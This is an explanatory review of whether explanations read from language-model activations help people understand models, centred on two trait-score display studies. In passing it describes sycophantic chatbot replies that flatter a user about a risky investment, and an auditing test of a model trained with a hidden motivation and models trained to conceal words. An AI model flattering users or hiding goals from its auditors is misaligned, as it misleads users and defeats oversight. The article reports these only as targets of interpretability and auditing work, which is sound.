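# Do explanations read from a model's activations help people understand it? The evidence from human studies

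## What these explanations are and how understanding is measured

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and writes its reply one token at a time. It processes the text in a series of steps called layers. At each layer, the model computes an activation for every token, which is a list of numbers, usually several thousand long. Later layers use the information in these activations to choose the next token, but the raw numbers mean nothing to a person looking at them.

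Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what these internal numbers represent and do. Specialists built most of its tools for other specialists. More recently, researchers have begun to turn activations into words, which non-specialists could in principle use too. Such an explanation is activation-grounded, meaning that its words come from the model's activations and not from the visible text alone. Experiments are needed to find out whether people who receive these explanations understand the model better than people who don't, because how well an explanation reads doesn't show whether it helps.

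### From numbers to words

Suppose a user writes to a chatbot that she is about to put her life savings into a friend's restaurant, and asks whether that isn't a great idea. The chatbot replies that it is a wonderful way to back a friend and that her confidence will carry her far. Activations can yield three quite different sorts of explanation for this reply. (The sample explanations of it below are all invented.)

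The most compact explanation is a set of trait scores. A trait score is a number that measures how strongly an activation points in the direction associated with a named trait. Researchers find that direction by contrasting replies that show the trait with replies that show its opposite. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, built a chatbot-design interface around eight traits and gave each a pair of opposite labels. A score of 0.3 on empathy appears as 0.3 for "empathetic" and 0 for "unempathetic"; a score of −0.3 appears the other way round. For the restaurant reply, a user might see "sycophantic 0.7, empathetic 0.4, respectful 0.5". These scores take a second to read, but they cover only the traits the designers thought of and are useful only if they are accurate. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation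 Improves User Calibration*, point out that their own later interface would mislead users if it indicated low toxicity while the model behaved toxically.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that splits an activation into a few active components, called features, drawn from a large learned set. It doesn't need a list of traits chosen in advance. The activation *h* is approximately *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …, where *b* is a constant, each *d* is a learned direction (one per feature), and each *z* measures how active that feature is. Nearly all the *z* values are zero. Training rewards the network only for rebuilding the activation from few features. Šekrst and Geld (2026) stress in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the features therefore need not be readable and come without names.

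A person, or more often another language model, names each feature afterwards by reading the passages on which it is most active and writing a short phrase for what they have in common, called a feature description. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) gives "legal clauses" and "references to the 1980s" as typical examples. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found a feature in one of its Sonnet models that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek. The feature descriptions for the restaurant reply might include "praise for a personal decision", "opening a small business" and "requests for reassurance".

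An activation verbaliser is a language model trained to describe another model's activation, or answer questions about it, in ordinary sentences instead of a fixed vocabulary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one kind, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which is trained to write descriptions from which a second model can rebuild the activation. A verbaliser might write this about the restaurant reply: "User wants approval, not analysis. Reply heading towards warm encouragement; risk of losing the savings noted but left out."

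Such a reading gives much more information than "sycophantic 0.7", and more of it can be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their readings can get details wrong even when the theme is right. For a text about a historical dynasty, a reading might name a king whom the text never mentions. Researchers at Anthropic raise a subtler problem with activation oracles, their name for verbalisers that answer questions. A model may represent several facts about a user without combining them into the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to guess demographics can combine them itself, and its answer then describes an inference that the target model never made.

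A verbaliser may also just infer the nearby text from the activation and paraphrase it, which would tell the reader nothing that the transcript didn't already show. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides some evidence against this. It applied a verbaliser to three variants of one base model, each trained to conceal a word. The verbaliser gave three different answers on identical text, which paraphrase cannot explain. Such readings can therefore be grounded in the activation, though any given sentence may still be paraphrase.

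The user could also ask the chatbot why it answered as it did. It might write, "I was encouraging because backing a friend can be rewarding, and you sounded sure." This is a self-explanation, a model's own written account of its answer, produced as ordinary output. Self-explanations and a verbaliser's readings both come from language models and can be hard to tell apart, but only the verbaliser takes the activation as its input. Feldhus and Kopf judge that explanations of this kind are more plausible than those from other methods but are not guaranteed to be faithful, which means stating what actually drove the model's output.

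### Tasks that can show understanding

A person who understands a model should be able to use that understanding, so researchers can test for it by having people predict the model's output on a new input, spot a wrong answer, or find a flaw in the model.

In a prediction task, the participant studies how the model handled one input and then predicts what it will do with another. Simulation accuracy is the share of these predictions that are correct. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which used AI systems as the predictors, gives the example of two patients whose records differ only in age. The model diagnoses heart disease in one but not the other, so age affected the diagnosis, and a good explanation of the first diagnosis should help a reader predict the second. The new input must be chosen carefully, because some inputs barely test the explanation.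 In an example the paper takes from earlier work, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights, and the participant must then predict whether it will say a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. That depends mostly on guessing the weight the model assigns to a dollar bill, however good the explanation is.

An accuracy figure means little without a control group, people who do the same task without the explanation. Suppose researchers collect 20 new messages in which users float doubtful plans. The restaurant chatbot goes along with 12 of the plans and objects to 8. Each group makes 20 predictions, one per message:

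| What the chatbot did | Messages | Correct, no explanation | Correct, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went along with the plan | 12 | 9 | 10 |
| Objected | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 20 | 12 | 15 |
| Simulation accuracy | | 12/20 = 60% | 15/20 = 75% |

The gain is 75 − 60 = 15 percentage points. On its own the 75% looks impressive, yet a participant who wrote "goes along" every time, having understood nothing, would have scored 60%. Because a high baseline leaves little room to improve, Mayne and colleagues also divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

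(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

In this example, the value is 0.15 ÷ 0.40 = 0.375, so the explanation removed three of the eight errors. A value of 1 would mean perfect prediction, 0 would mean the explanation didn't help, and a negative value would mean it misled people. Twenty predictions per condition are far too few to conclude anything. If the explanation made no difference and all 40 predictions were independent, a gap at least this wide in either direction would occur about half the time.

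The studies of trait scores use a related measure. Participants rate how strongly each trait will show in the chatbot's behaviour. The calibration error is the distance between their ratings and a set of reference scores, so a lower error is better.

Spotting wrong answers is closer to what people need to do with a chatbot day to day. The participant sees a question and the model's answer, with or without an explanation, and decides whether to accept the answer. Scoring has to count both the wrong answers caught and the right answers rejected, since a person who rejects everything catches every error. It also has to allow for explanations that make people's judgments worse, because a fluent explanation of a wrong answer may persuade someone who would otherwise have doubted it.

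In flaw-finding tests, an auditor has time to investigate a model, and the flaw can be planted or natural. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which researchers trained a model to have one hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe, and the auditor had to name the motivation. The auditors were AI agents, so the result is not direct evidence about people. When researchers plant a flaw, they know the right answer and can count successes. Natural flaws are more realistic but harder to score. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read its activations with an NLA, saw repeated references to the user being "really" a Russian speaker, and then found faulty training data. People made this discovery, but no second team looked for the same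 fault without the NLA, so nobody knows how much the readings contributed.

### Liking, trust and confidence

Most studies also include a questionnaire, which is easier to run than any of these tasks, but participants can give the highest rating on every question without having predicted anything correctly. Karny and colleagues (2025) asked participants to rate on 7-point scales how well they could predict unintended behaviour, how well they could predict harmful unintended behaviour, how much they trusted the model, and whether they had got the chatbot personality they wanted. The group that saw the trait display also rated its usability.

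The answers can measure liking, trust or confidence. Liking is about the experience of using the tool. Trust is about the model, and roughly means being willing to rely on it. Confidence is a person's estimate of their own ability, which researchers can check against performance. For example, someone who gets 15 out of 20 predictions right but believes they got 19 right is overconfident.

Trust is the measure most easily mistaken for success. A good explanation of the restaurant reply should lower trust, because the user needs to learn that this chatbot flatters people who are about to lose their savings. More trust is an improvement only where the model deserves it. Karny and colleagues (2026) review earlier research in which even unfaithful explanations raised people's trust. When people could read a model's written reasoning, their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the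 output and less on the quality of the reasoning.

### One component or the whole behaviour

A person can know exactly what makes one feature active and still not know what the chatbot will write, because the reply depends on many features together and on what the later layers do with them. Feldhus and Kopf call describing single neurons and features a necessary first step, and say that how they combine still has to be explained. The two also report that even this first step has been unreliable. A 2023 project labelled all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older model, but only about 1,000 of the descriptions scored 0.8 or better, on a scale from 0 to 1, at predicting when their neuron would be active. SAE features are meant to be easier to describe than neurons, which are the network's raw units. The early paper *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023)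 reported that they were, based on automated scoring.

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) removed the 16 most active features for a prompt in hundreds of different combinations and checked whether the features' separate effects on the output summed to their joint effect. The effects mostly added up. In one grammar task, the separate effects left only about 2% of the variation unexplained for the median prompt. But they did not add up completely in any of 57 settings, and in an experiment on steering a model through hard exam questions, the sums ranked the combinations rather poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.59. Allowing for interactions between pairs of features raised the correlation to 0.78.

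This is more encouraging for engineers than for someone reading labels, because Ma and colleagues learned each feature's effect by repeatedly intervening on the model. A reader given the label "requests for reassurance" knows when the feature is active but has to guess what it does. An inactive feature is also hard to interpret. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that a specialised feature can take over the work of a broader one, so "opening a small business" might stay inactive because a "restaurants" feature already carries that information. Their survey of 138 studies treats the accuracy of a description, its faithfulness to the model's computation and its usefulness for a task as separate claims that need separate tests. A study in which people match descriptions to features therefore measures how well they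 understand the model's components. To show that they understand its behaviour, a study has to test whether they can predict what the model does, catch its errors or discover its flaws.

### Faithful and helpful are different properties

Researchers usually test an explanation's faithfulness by intervening on the model's activations. Šekrst and Geld recount a well-known case in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento", as expected if it had used the Texas feature to reach its original answer. Such tests can still mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which an edit changed the answer through a route that the model does not normally use.

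NLAs are tested differently in training, by whether a second model can rebuild the activation from the description. Šekrst and Geld argue that passing this test shows only that the text identifies the activation. Text can do that without explaining the activation, just as a library shelf mark can identify a book without describing its contents.

A faithful explanation can be useless to the person who gets it. "The reply came from a learned tendency to agree with users" may be true of the restaurant chatbot, but it doesn't help with the 8 out of 20 messages where the chatbot didn't follow that tendency. A complete list of several hundred active features might be more faithful, but no one would read a list that long.

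A wrong explanation can also help people predict a model's behaviour. Suppose a chatbot says it encourages people who sound sure of themselves, when it is actually responding to leading questions ("isn't that a great idea?"). Confident people ask a lot of leading questions, so a reader who follows the wrong rule will predict quite well until a nervous user asks one. Mayne and colleagues have evidence that much of an explanation's predictive value can arise without access to the model's workings. They replaced each model's self-explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. Averaged within five model families, the self-explanations achieved 30 to 36% of the possible gain in the AI predictors' accuracy, and the substitutes achieved 28 to 33%. They interpret the remaining difference as a sign of real self-knowledge, which it may be. They also define a faithful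 explanation as one that helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. By that definition, the wrong rule about confident users would count as faithful.

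## Chatbot designers shown trait scores: a study of 80 people

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2024) built TalkTuner, a dashboard that shows, beside the chat window, what the model has inferred about the user, such as their level of education. The information comes from linear probes, simple classifiers that take the model's activations as input. Users have reason to want it because a model may give worse answers to someone who seems less educated, and they couldn't tell from the answers alone.

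The dashboard also let users change the model's picture of them. According to Karny and colleagues, the dashboard led people to report more transparency and a better experience with the chatbot, but these reports don't show whether anyone got better at predicting what the chatbot would write.

In *Neural Transparency* (November 2025), Karny and colleagues built a display that describes the chatbot instead of the user. It is meant for people who design their own chatbots by writing a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before any conversation starts. Someone who asks for a supportive companion could see, before chatting, that their instructions are likely to produce a chatbot that flatters.

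### How a system prompt becomes a score

The chatbot ran on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. For each of eight traits, the researchers had another model, Claude Haiku 3.5, write five pairs of opposing system prompts and 40 situations, such as a close friend losing a job. In one empathy pair, the first prompt tells the chatbot to listen actively and show real care, and the second tells it to stay detached and treat the person's feelings as irrelevant. Llama answered every situation under all ten prompts, which gave 400 replies per trait.

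A third model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated how strongly each reply showed the trait, from 0 to 100. The researchers discarded replies meant to show the trait that scored below 50 and replies meant to show its opposite that scored above 50. They averaged the activations across each remaining reply, then across each group of replies. The trait direction is the average for the trait minus the average for its opposite.

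To score a new system prompt, they took the activation at its last token and measured how far it reaches along the trait direction, a calculation called projection. Suppose activations were only two numbers long (the figures here are invented):

- The empathetic replies average (4, 5) and the detached replies average (1, 1).
- The trait direction is (4 − 1, 5 − 1) = (3, 4), and its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5.
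- A new system prompt produces the activation (2, 1).
- Its projection is (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) ÷ 5 = 2.
- Dividing by the length of the direction once more gives 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4.

The researchers added the second division because projections differed greatly in size between traits. The scales still didn't match, so they had Haiku write 50 prompts per trait that expressed the trait or its opposite as strongly as possible, and used the most extreme scores as the ends of the scale. If the highest-scoring empathy prompt reached 0.8, the example prompt would appear on the chart as 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5 for "empathetic".

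On this scale, shorter prompts got more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning. A score of zero also doesn't necessarily mean neutral. In the example, the average of the detached replies, (1, 1), scores (3 + 4) ÷ 25 = 0.28, so a prompt that put the model in that state would still score as somewhat "empathetic". Subtracting a neutral baseline before projecting would fix this, but the paper describes no such step.

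### What the validation covers

To check the scores, Karny and colleagues asked Haiku to write system prompts that would express each trait at a given level from 1 to 5. They collected five prompts per level, or 25 per trait, and measured how well the requested level predicted the score using R², the share of the variation in scores that the requested level accounts for. An R² of 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship.

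R² ranged from 0.73 to 0.90 for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity. It was 0.56 to 0.57 for sycophancy and encouragement, and only 0.34 for hallucination (making things up). Two of the three traits included for safety reasons were thus among the three weakest. The researchers suggest that hallucination is hard to elicit, and that the model's refusals may have left fewer examples of safety-related traits generally. The figures are probably slightly too high, because the researchers used the same kind of regression on these prompts to choose which layer to read.

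A larger gap in the validation is that they compared the scores with the trait level requested in the prompt, not with the chatbot's behaviour. A prompt can ask for sycophancy at level 4 and a small model can fail to deliver it. A score that tracked only the prompt's wording would pass this test just as well as one that predicted behaviour. The validation is therefore much stronger evidence that the scores show how much empathy a prompt asks for than that they predict how empathetic the chatbot will be.

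There is better evidence that the directions themselves correspond to traits. The method is now common, and *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies it to 53 traits. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) tested such directions by adding them to a different model's activations while it wrote. They changed the traits in the output 3 to 10 times as much as random directions and directions built from shuffled labels, which had almost no effect. So adding a trait direction does change how a model behaves, but reading a score off the last token of a system prompt, before the user has typed anything, is a different operation and needs its own evidence.

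### The experiment

Karny and colleagues recruited 80 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. They were 20 to 69 years old, with an average age of 42. Each person had to write a system prompt of at least 100 characters to create an AI companion that could provide emotional support in difficult times.

Everyone then filled in a questionnaire. They rated their trust in the model and their own predictive ability, and they predicted their chatbot's score on each of the eight traits, from 0 to 10.

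The two groups' experiences differed only after this point. The 42 people in the chart group clicked a button and saw their prompt's scores as a sunburst, a ring of labelled wedges that stick out further for stronger traits. Hovering over a wedge showed a short description and a percentage. The other 38 saw a panel that defined the traits but gave no scores. Both groups had ten minutes to chat and could rewrite the prompt as often as they liked, though people in the chart group had to generate a new chart after rewriting. In a second questionnaire, participants answered the questions about trust and predictive ability again, and said whether they had arrived at the character they wanted.

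Each person predicted the traits only once, before the chart appeared, so the study cannot show whether the chart made anyone's predictions more accurate. The paper reports no evidence that the chart group was better at anticipating unintended behaviour, but that result rests on the participants' ratings of their own ability. The same team's follow-up with 246 people did collect ratings after the display.

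### Off on 11 of 15 traits

The predictions measure how well people anticipate trait scores without help. Each of the eight traits has two poles, making 16 labels. The researchers dropped "toxic" because no participant's prompt produced any score for it. On 11 of the remaining 15, the average prediction differed significantly from the average score. People expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, factual, honest, funny and casual than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic, formal and serious. The gaps for "respectful" and "antisocial" were smaller.

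MIT's *3 Questions* (2026), an interview with the senior author, Pat Pataranutaporn, reports that people "incorrectly predicted its personality on 11 of the 15 traits". This overstates the finding, because the study didn't measure the chatbots' personalities. It compared people's guesses with a projection of their own system prompt, and the projection for hallucination had barely passed validation. The researchers had saved every conversation, so independent raters could have judged how empathetic or sycophantic each chatbot actually was, and both the guesses and the scores could have been checked against those ratings.

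Six of the eleven errors also overlap, because they come from three pairs of opposite traits: "funny" and "serious", "casual" and "formal", and "honest" and "sycophantic". A person who expects too much humour, for example, will usually expect too little seriousness.

The headline result also depends on treating participants' ratings and the chart scores as if they were on the same scale. If someone rated empathy at 9 out of 10, the researchers converted that to 0.8 for "empathetic", because 9 is four of the five steps from the midpoint to the top of the scale. If the chart score was 0.5, they counted the rating as an overestimate of 0.3. But 0.5 on the chart means half the highest score that any of Haiku's synthetic prompts achieved, which the participant could not have known when choosing 9.

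The scale's quirks could push the results in the observed direction. Shorter prompts scored higher, so if one-sentence prompts set the top of the scale, anyone who wrote more would get a lower score for the same content and appear to have overestimated. A misplaced zero point could explain why people underestimated "serious", the largest gap of all, which prompt length can't explain. Karny and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. They say the conversion may have made predictions look more extreme than people intended, because people had only five steps to choose from on each side of the midpoint.

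The predictions look better when judged by correlation, which doesn't depend on units. On all 15 labels, people who predicted more of a trait tended to have prompts that scored higher on it. For empathy the correlation was 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. These participants had a fair idea of which prompts would score high, without a chart to help them. They may well have been too optimistic about the level of the scores, since designers tend to expect what they asked for, but this study can't separate their optimism from the scale's peculiarities.

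### Did the chart raise trust?

After the chat, the two groups differed on one measure:

| | Chart (42 people) | Definitions only (38 people) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 8.19 | 9.13 | .452 |
| Different prompts written | 1.64 | 1.58 | .783 |
| Arrived at the character they wanted (1–7) | 6.21 | 5.97 | .315 |
| Trust in the model (1–7) | 5.60 | 5.13 | .042 |

The p value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the chart had no effect, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below .05. The groups also did not differ in how they rated their own ability to predict unintended behaviour in general (p = .525) or harmful unintended behaviour (p = .440), or in the trait scores of their final chatbots. The trust gap of 0.47 points is a small-to-medium effect (d = 0.46), a little under half the typical spread between individuals.

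Karny and colleagues tested directly whether the rise in trust from the first questionnaire to the second differed between the groups, and found no significant difference (p = .437). Their abstract nevertheless says that the interface "significantly increased user trust", and they kept that claim in the version published in the proceedings of a 2026 conference on intelligent user interfaces.

The two results are compatible because the chart group started out more trusting. When the reported test statistics are converted to the same units as d, the groups were about 0.29 apart before anyone had seen a chart and 0.46 apart afterwards, so more than half of the final difference was there at the start. The paper attributes the later gap to the chart because the earlier one was not significant (p = .193), but that doesn't show that the groups started out equal.

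Because participants were randomly assigned, it is legitimate to compare only their final ratings, and comparing changes can be noisier. The usual solution is to compare final trust while adjusting for starting trust, but the paper does not report this. On the change scores, a rough 95% interval runs from a fall of about 0.26 to a rise of about 0.61 in standardised units, so the chart may have raised trust moderately or not at all.

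The number of tests weakens the result further. The trust finding is one of ten comparisons on the questionnaire items, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. Three of the ten compare the groups before the chart appeared, so only seven could have shown an effect of the chart. With seven independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one p value below .05 is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. These tests overlap, so 30% is only a rough guide, but a p value of .042 would not be significant after any standard correction for seven tests.

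Even if the rise in trust were well established, it would be hard to attribute to the activations. The comparison group got definitions, with no chart or numbers about their own chatbot. A chart filled in by a language model that had read the system prompt might have had the same effect, as might a chart of plausible random numbers. It is also unclear whether trust should have risen, since the chart showed a less honest and more sycophantic chatbot than people had predicted. The chart also showed every participant an empty "toxic" wedge, which may have reassured them.

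The chart group liked the display, rating its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again at 6.05. One participant described something close to the intended use, saying the chart indicated that the chatbot was not prioritising honesty, despite explicit instructions, and that the chatbot then gave false information. That is a single comment, though, and others in the group praised the chatbot without mentioning the chart.

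### Why so little changed

Karny and colleagues offer several reasons for the null results. The task may have been too easy, since most sensible prompts for an emotional-support companion produce something acceptable, and toxicity or hallucination may not have seemed pressing. Both groups rated their satisfaction at about 6 out of 7, which fits this explanation. People also had only one session to learn how wording affects scores, and participants in both groups complained that ten minutes was too short. The researchers also suspect that people glanced at the chart without thinking about it. They propose adding prompts that make users stop and reason, and highlighting the words in a system prompt that most affect each score.

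The design also gave participants few chances to benefit from the chart. They wrote about 1.6 prompts on average, so many never revised their first attempt. With groups of 42 and 38, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was about d = 0.63 or larger, so it would probably have missed a modest benefit.

The model may have been part of the problem too. For their follow-up study, Karny and colleagues switched to a larger version of Llama because smaller models, including the one these 80 people used, behaved too inconsistently in conversation for reliable analysis. If a chatbot's behaviour varies that much under the same instructions, a chart computed from the instructions alone can't predict it well, and the participants who left their prompts unchanged may have lost little by ignoring the chart.

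## Chatbot users shown trait scores during a conversation: a study of 246 people

The study of 80 chatbot designers left open whether seeing trait scores makes people's predictions more accurate. Karny and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, in which 246 people rated a chatbot's traits with or without a display of trait scores. People with a display came closer to the reference scores. However, the display showed the same readings that were used as reference scores, so it is hard to say what these people had learned.

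The second study also tracked the chatbot's trait scores during a conversation. A chatbot that starts out level-headed can become flattering or romantic over many messages, and the change may be too gradual for the user to notice. A chart computed once from the system prompt can't show that change.

### Two chats with two chatbots

The participants were adults in the United States, recruited through Prolific, with an average age of 40. Each took part in two sessions, with a different chatbot persona in each. The assistant persona was formal and compliant. The role-play persona was bold, independent and willing to take on any character. The researchers balanced the order, so about half of each group talked to the role-play persona second.

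In both sessions, participants first read the chatbot's system prompt, clicking to uncover one sentence at a time. They then rated how strongly they expected the chatbot to show six traits: sycophancy, empathy, toxicity, romanticness, sophistication and how robotic it seemed. Each scale ran from −10 to +10 with opposite labels at the ends, such as "sycophantic" and "honest". Participants then chatted with the chatbot for ten minutes about whatever they liked and rated the six traits again.

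Nobody had a display in the first session, which gave the researchers a baseline for each person. For the second, they randomly assigned people to three groups:

- The control group (81 people) saw definitions of the six traits, as everyone had in the first session.
- The static group (85 people) saw a sunburst chart of the scores computed from the system prompt. It never changed.
- The updating group (80 people) saw the same chart, recomputed after every message, and a panel plotting how a chosen trait had moved from turn to turn. After each turn, the interface also flagged the trait that had changed most, with pulsing highlights and a note in the chat.

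The scores came from trait directions, as in the earlier study, but the model was larger (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct). The interface read each new score at the last token of the user's message, before the model began its reply.

This design is stronger than the first study's. All three groups practiced the same amount, so practice can't explain a difference between them. The display groups had a lesson in reading the chart before the first session, but the groups' ratings were about equally accurate in that session, so the lesson alone doesn't explain the later gains.

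### How the calibration error works

The main outcome was the calibration error. With the ratings and the reference scores both on a scale from −1 to 1, the calculation takes the gap for each trait, squares it, averages the six squares and takes the square root:

calibration error = √[(gap₁² + gap₂² + … + gap₆²) ÷ 6]

Suppose a participant gives the following ratings after the chat (all the figures are invented):

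| Trait (positive end) | Rating | Rating ÷ 10 | Reference score | Gap | Gap squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic | 9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Honest | 6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Respectful | 8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Human-like | 3 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| Romantic | −10 | −1.0 | −0.2 | −0.8 | 0.64 |
| Sophisticated | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

The squares add up to 2.18. Dividing by 6 gives 0.363, whose square root is 0.60, which corresponds to a typical miss of 6 points on the participant's own scale. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so empathy and romanticness account for more than half of the total.

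Karny and colleagues compared the ratings people made before the chat with a reference score computed from the system prompt. They compared the ratings made afterwards with that same score, the score at the last turn, and the average score over all turns. They treat the comparison with the average as the most important, because they asked people to make the second ratings after seeing the whole conversation.

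### What the displays changed

Without a display, people's ratings were far from the scores. In the first session, the average error before the chat was 0.57 for the assistant and 0.63 for the role-play persona, so the invented participant above is fairly typical. People put a trait on the correct side of zero only about 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

In the second session, the two display groups combined had lower errors than the control group on every comparison. In the table, a negative d means a lower error.

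| Rating made | Compared with | Either display against none | Updating against static |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | Score from the system prompt | d = −0.49 (p < .001) | Not significant |
| After the chat | Score from the system prompt | d = −0.34 (p = .013) | Not significant |
| After the chat | Score at the last turn | d = −0.35 (p = .009) | Not significant |
| After the chat | Average score over the chat | d = −0.36 (p = .008) | d = −0.32 (p = .037) |

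If errors were normally distributed, a d of −0.36 would mean that the average person with a display did better than about 64% of the control group. A rough 95% interval for d runs from −0.63 to −0.09. The standard deviation of individual errors, inferred from the reported statistics, was about 0.17, so the displays lowered the error by roughly 0.06, from around 0.65. On the participants' scale, the typical error fell from six and a half points to about six.

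This pooled figure also combines two displays with different results. If we take both contrasts at face value, error was lower than in the control group by about 0.52 d in the updating group and about 0.20 d in the static group. With groups of this size, a difference of 0.20 could easily be chance. According to the paper's abstract, both displays improved people's evaluations, but on the main measure most of the improvement came from the updating one.

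The evidence that an updating display works better than a static one is weaker than the evidence that displays have some effect. The difference was significant on one of four comparisons, and its p-value of .037 would not be significant after correcting for all four. Karny and colleagues argue that they needed no correction because they had planned two contrasts that don't overlap statistically, but that doesn't account for testing the contrasts on four outcomes. They also did not preregister the study by publishing their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, so readers can't check that they chose the average score before seeing the results, though their reason for preferring it is sensible. The difference remained significant, at p = .018, when the researchers adjusted for each person's accuracy in the first session.

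The display improved results on the main measure mostly for the role-play persona (p = .024 for the difference between personas). Karny and colleagues suggest that the role-play chatbot was harder to judge because its behaviour varied more, which made a live display more useful. In simulated conversations, a single message moved the role-play chatbot's scores by 0.25 on average, compared with 0.23 for the assistant. That difference is statistically significant, but it seems too small to explain why the display helped with one persona and hardly at all with the other.

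In the questionnaires, the control group's ratings of their own ability to predict the model rose by 0.41 points on a 7-point scale over the study (p = .046), and their trust in it rose by 0.27 (p = .014). The display groups showed no such rise in self-rated ability, which Karny and colleagues interpret as a sign that the displays tempered overconfidence. This is plausible, since the control group grew more confident without becoming more accurate. But a rise that is significant in one group and not in another doesn't establish that the groups differ. And a chart that keeps contradicting someone's impressions will probably make them less sure of themselves even if the chart is wrong.

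### Did people learn about the chatbot or read the chart?

The largest effect on the calibration error, d = −0.49, is also the easiest to explain away, because people in the display groups could copy the scores. They filled in their ratings before the chat with the sunburst beside the form, and the researchers then compared those ratings with the scores that the sunburst displayed. Someone who knew nothing about language models could have done well this way, while the control group had to guess. The result shows that people can read the chart and are willing to accept its scores, but it is no evidence that they could anticipate what the chatbot would write.

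The objection that people were simply seeing the answer is weaker for the ratings made after the chat. In reply to it, Karny and colleagues point out that the average score never appeared on screen. To match it, people had to combine what they had seen over the whole conversation into one judgment.

The results provide some support for this. The second rating form appeared inside the chat area, so the display to its left probably stayed in view, and people in the updating group could have copied the latest chart. If they had, they should have had a clear advantage over the static group when the researchers compared ratings with the score at the last turn. They had no significant advantage, so most of them probably weren't copying the final chart.

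But integrating a series of scores is different from integrating a series of replies. If the empathy scores over four turns were 0.1, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.2, a participant could estimate the average, 0.1, from the four dots on the panel without reading anything the chatbot wrote. People in the updating group also reported checking the display more often than the static group did (d = 0.68) and referring to it more when making their ratings (d = 0.46). The form may have encouraged this by asking participants to rate the "activation level" of each trait, since a person who took that wording literally would have looked to the chart for the answer.

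The displays also did not make people any better at judging whether a trait scored above or below zero (p = .67). Copying the chart or learning to recognise when a chatbot was being sycophantic should have improved these judgements, but learning only that the scores are rarely extreme would not have.

That last kind of learning may account for the whole effect. In the worked example, the participant gave much stronger ratings than the scores justified. If they had moved every rating a tenth of the way towards zero, so that 9 became 8.1 and −10 became −9, the error would have fallen from 0.60 to 0.54. That drop is about as large as the improvement in the study, and the participant could have achieved it without knowing anything about this particular chatbot. A person who rated every trait at zero would have had an error of only 0.31.

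This explanation fits the results, but nobody has confirmed it. The side-of-zero measure is crude because it treats a score of 0.02 the same as 0.8. It also used the last turn, while participants were judging the whole chat. Karny and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could check whether the display groups' ratings were just less extreme, or whether people in those groups could also better tell high-scoring chatbots from low-scoring ones. If they could, learning the scale can't be the full explanation.

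The study had no task in which people had to notice a change in the chatbot's behaviour or predict the next one, although Pataranutaporn said in MIT's interview that people who see the display become "significantly better at recognizing and anticipating changes in AI behavior". The closest measure was the comparison with the score at the last turn. Karny and colleagues expected an advantage on it to indicate that people had followed the chatbot's behaviour in detail, but the updating display had no significant advantage over the static one.

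### Do the scores describe what the chatbot did?

Reading the chart would still be a useful skill if the chart were an accurate guide to the chatbot's behaviour, just as a patient can learn about their fever from a thermometer without understanding fevers. Much of the result's value therefore depends on how the researchers validated the scores.

The validation is better than in the earlier study. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 100 system prompts for each trait, ten at each level from 1 to 10, and the researchers computed scores for Llama's responses to 20 questions under each prompt. The requested level accounted for at least 90% of the variation in scores for each of the six traits. The researchers also got better directions for toxicity and sycophancy by generating more replies and using a stronger model to judge them. Every test prompt was three sentences long, which removed the earlier problem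 of short prompts getting more extreme scores.

The target is still the trait level that a prompt asked for, which the chatbot may not have delivered. Karny and colleagues had three people, one of them an author, rate 60 of the system prompts on the same 1 to 10 scale, and their ratings differed from the requested level by about one point on average. This confirms that Claude can write a prompt that sounds like a 7 for empathy. But the raters didn't read any replies, so the check doesn't show whether Llama, given that prompt, writes replies that a person would call empathetic, or whether the score goes up when it does.

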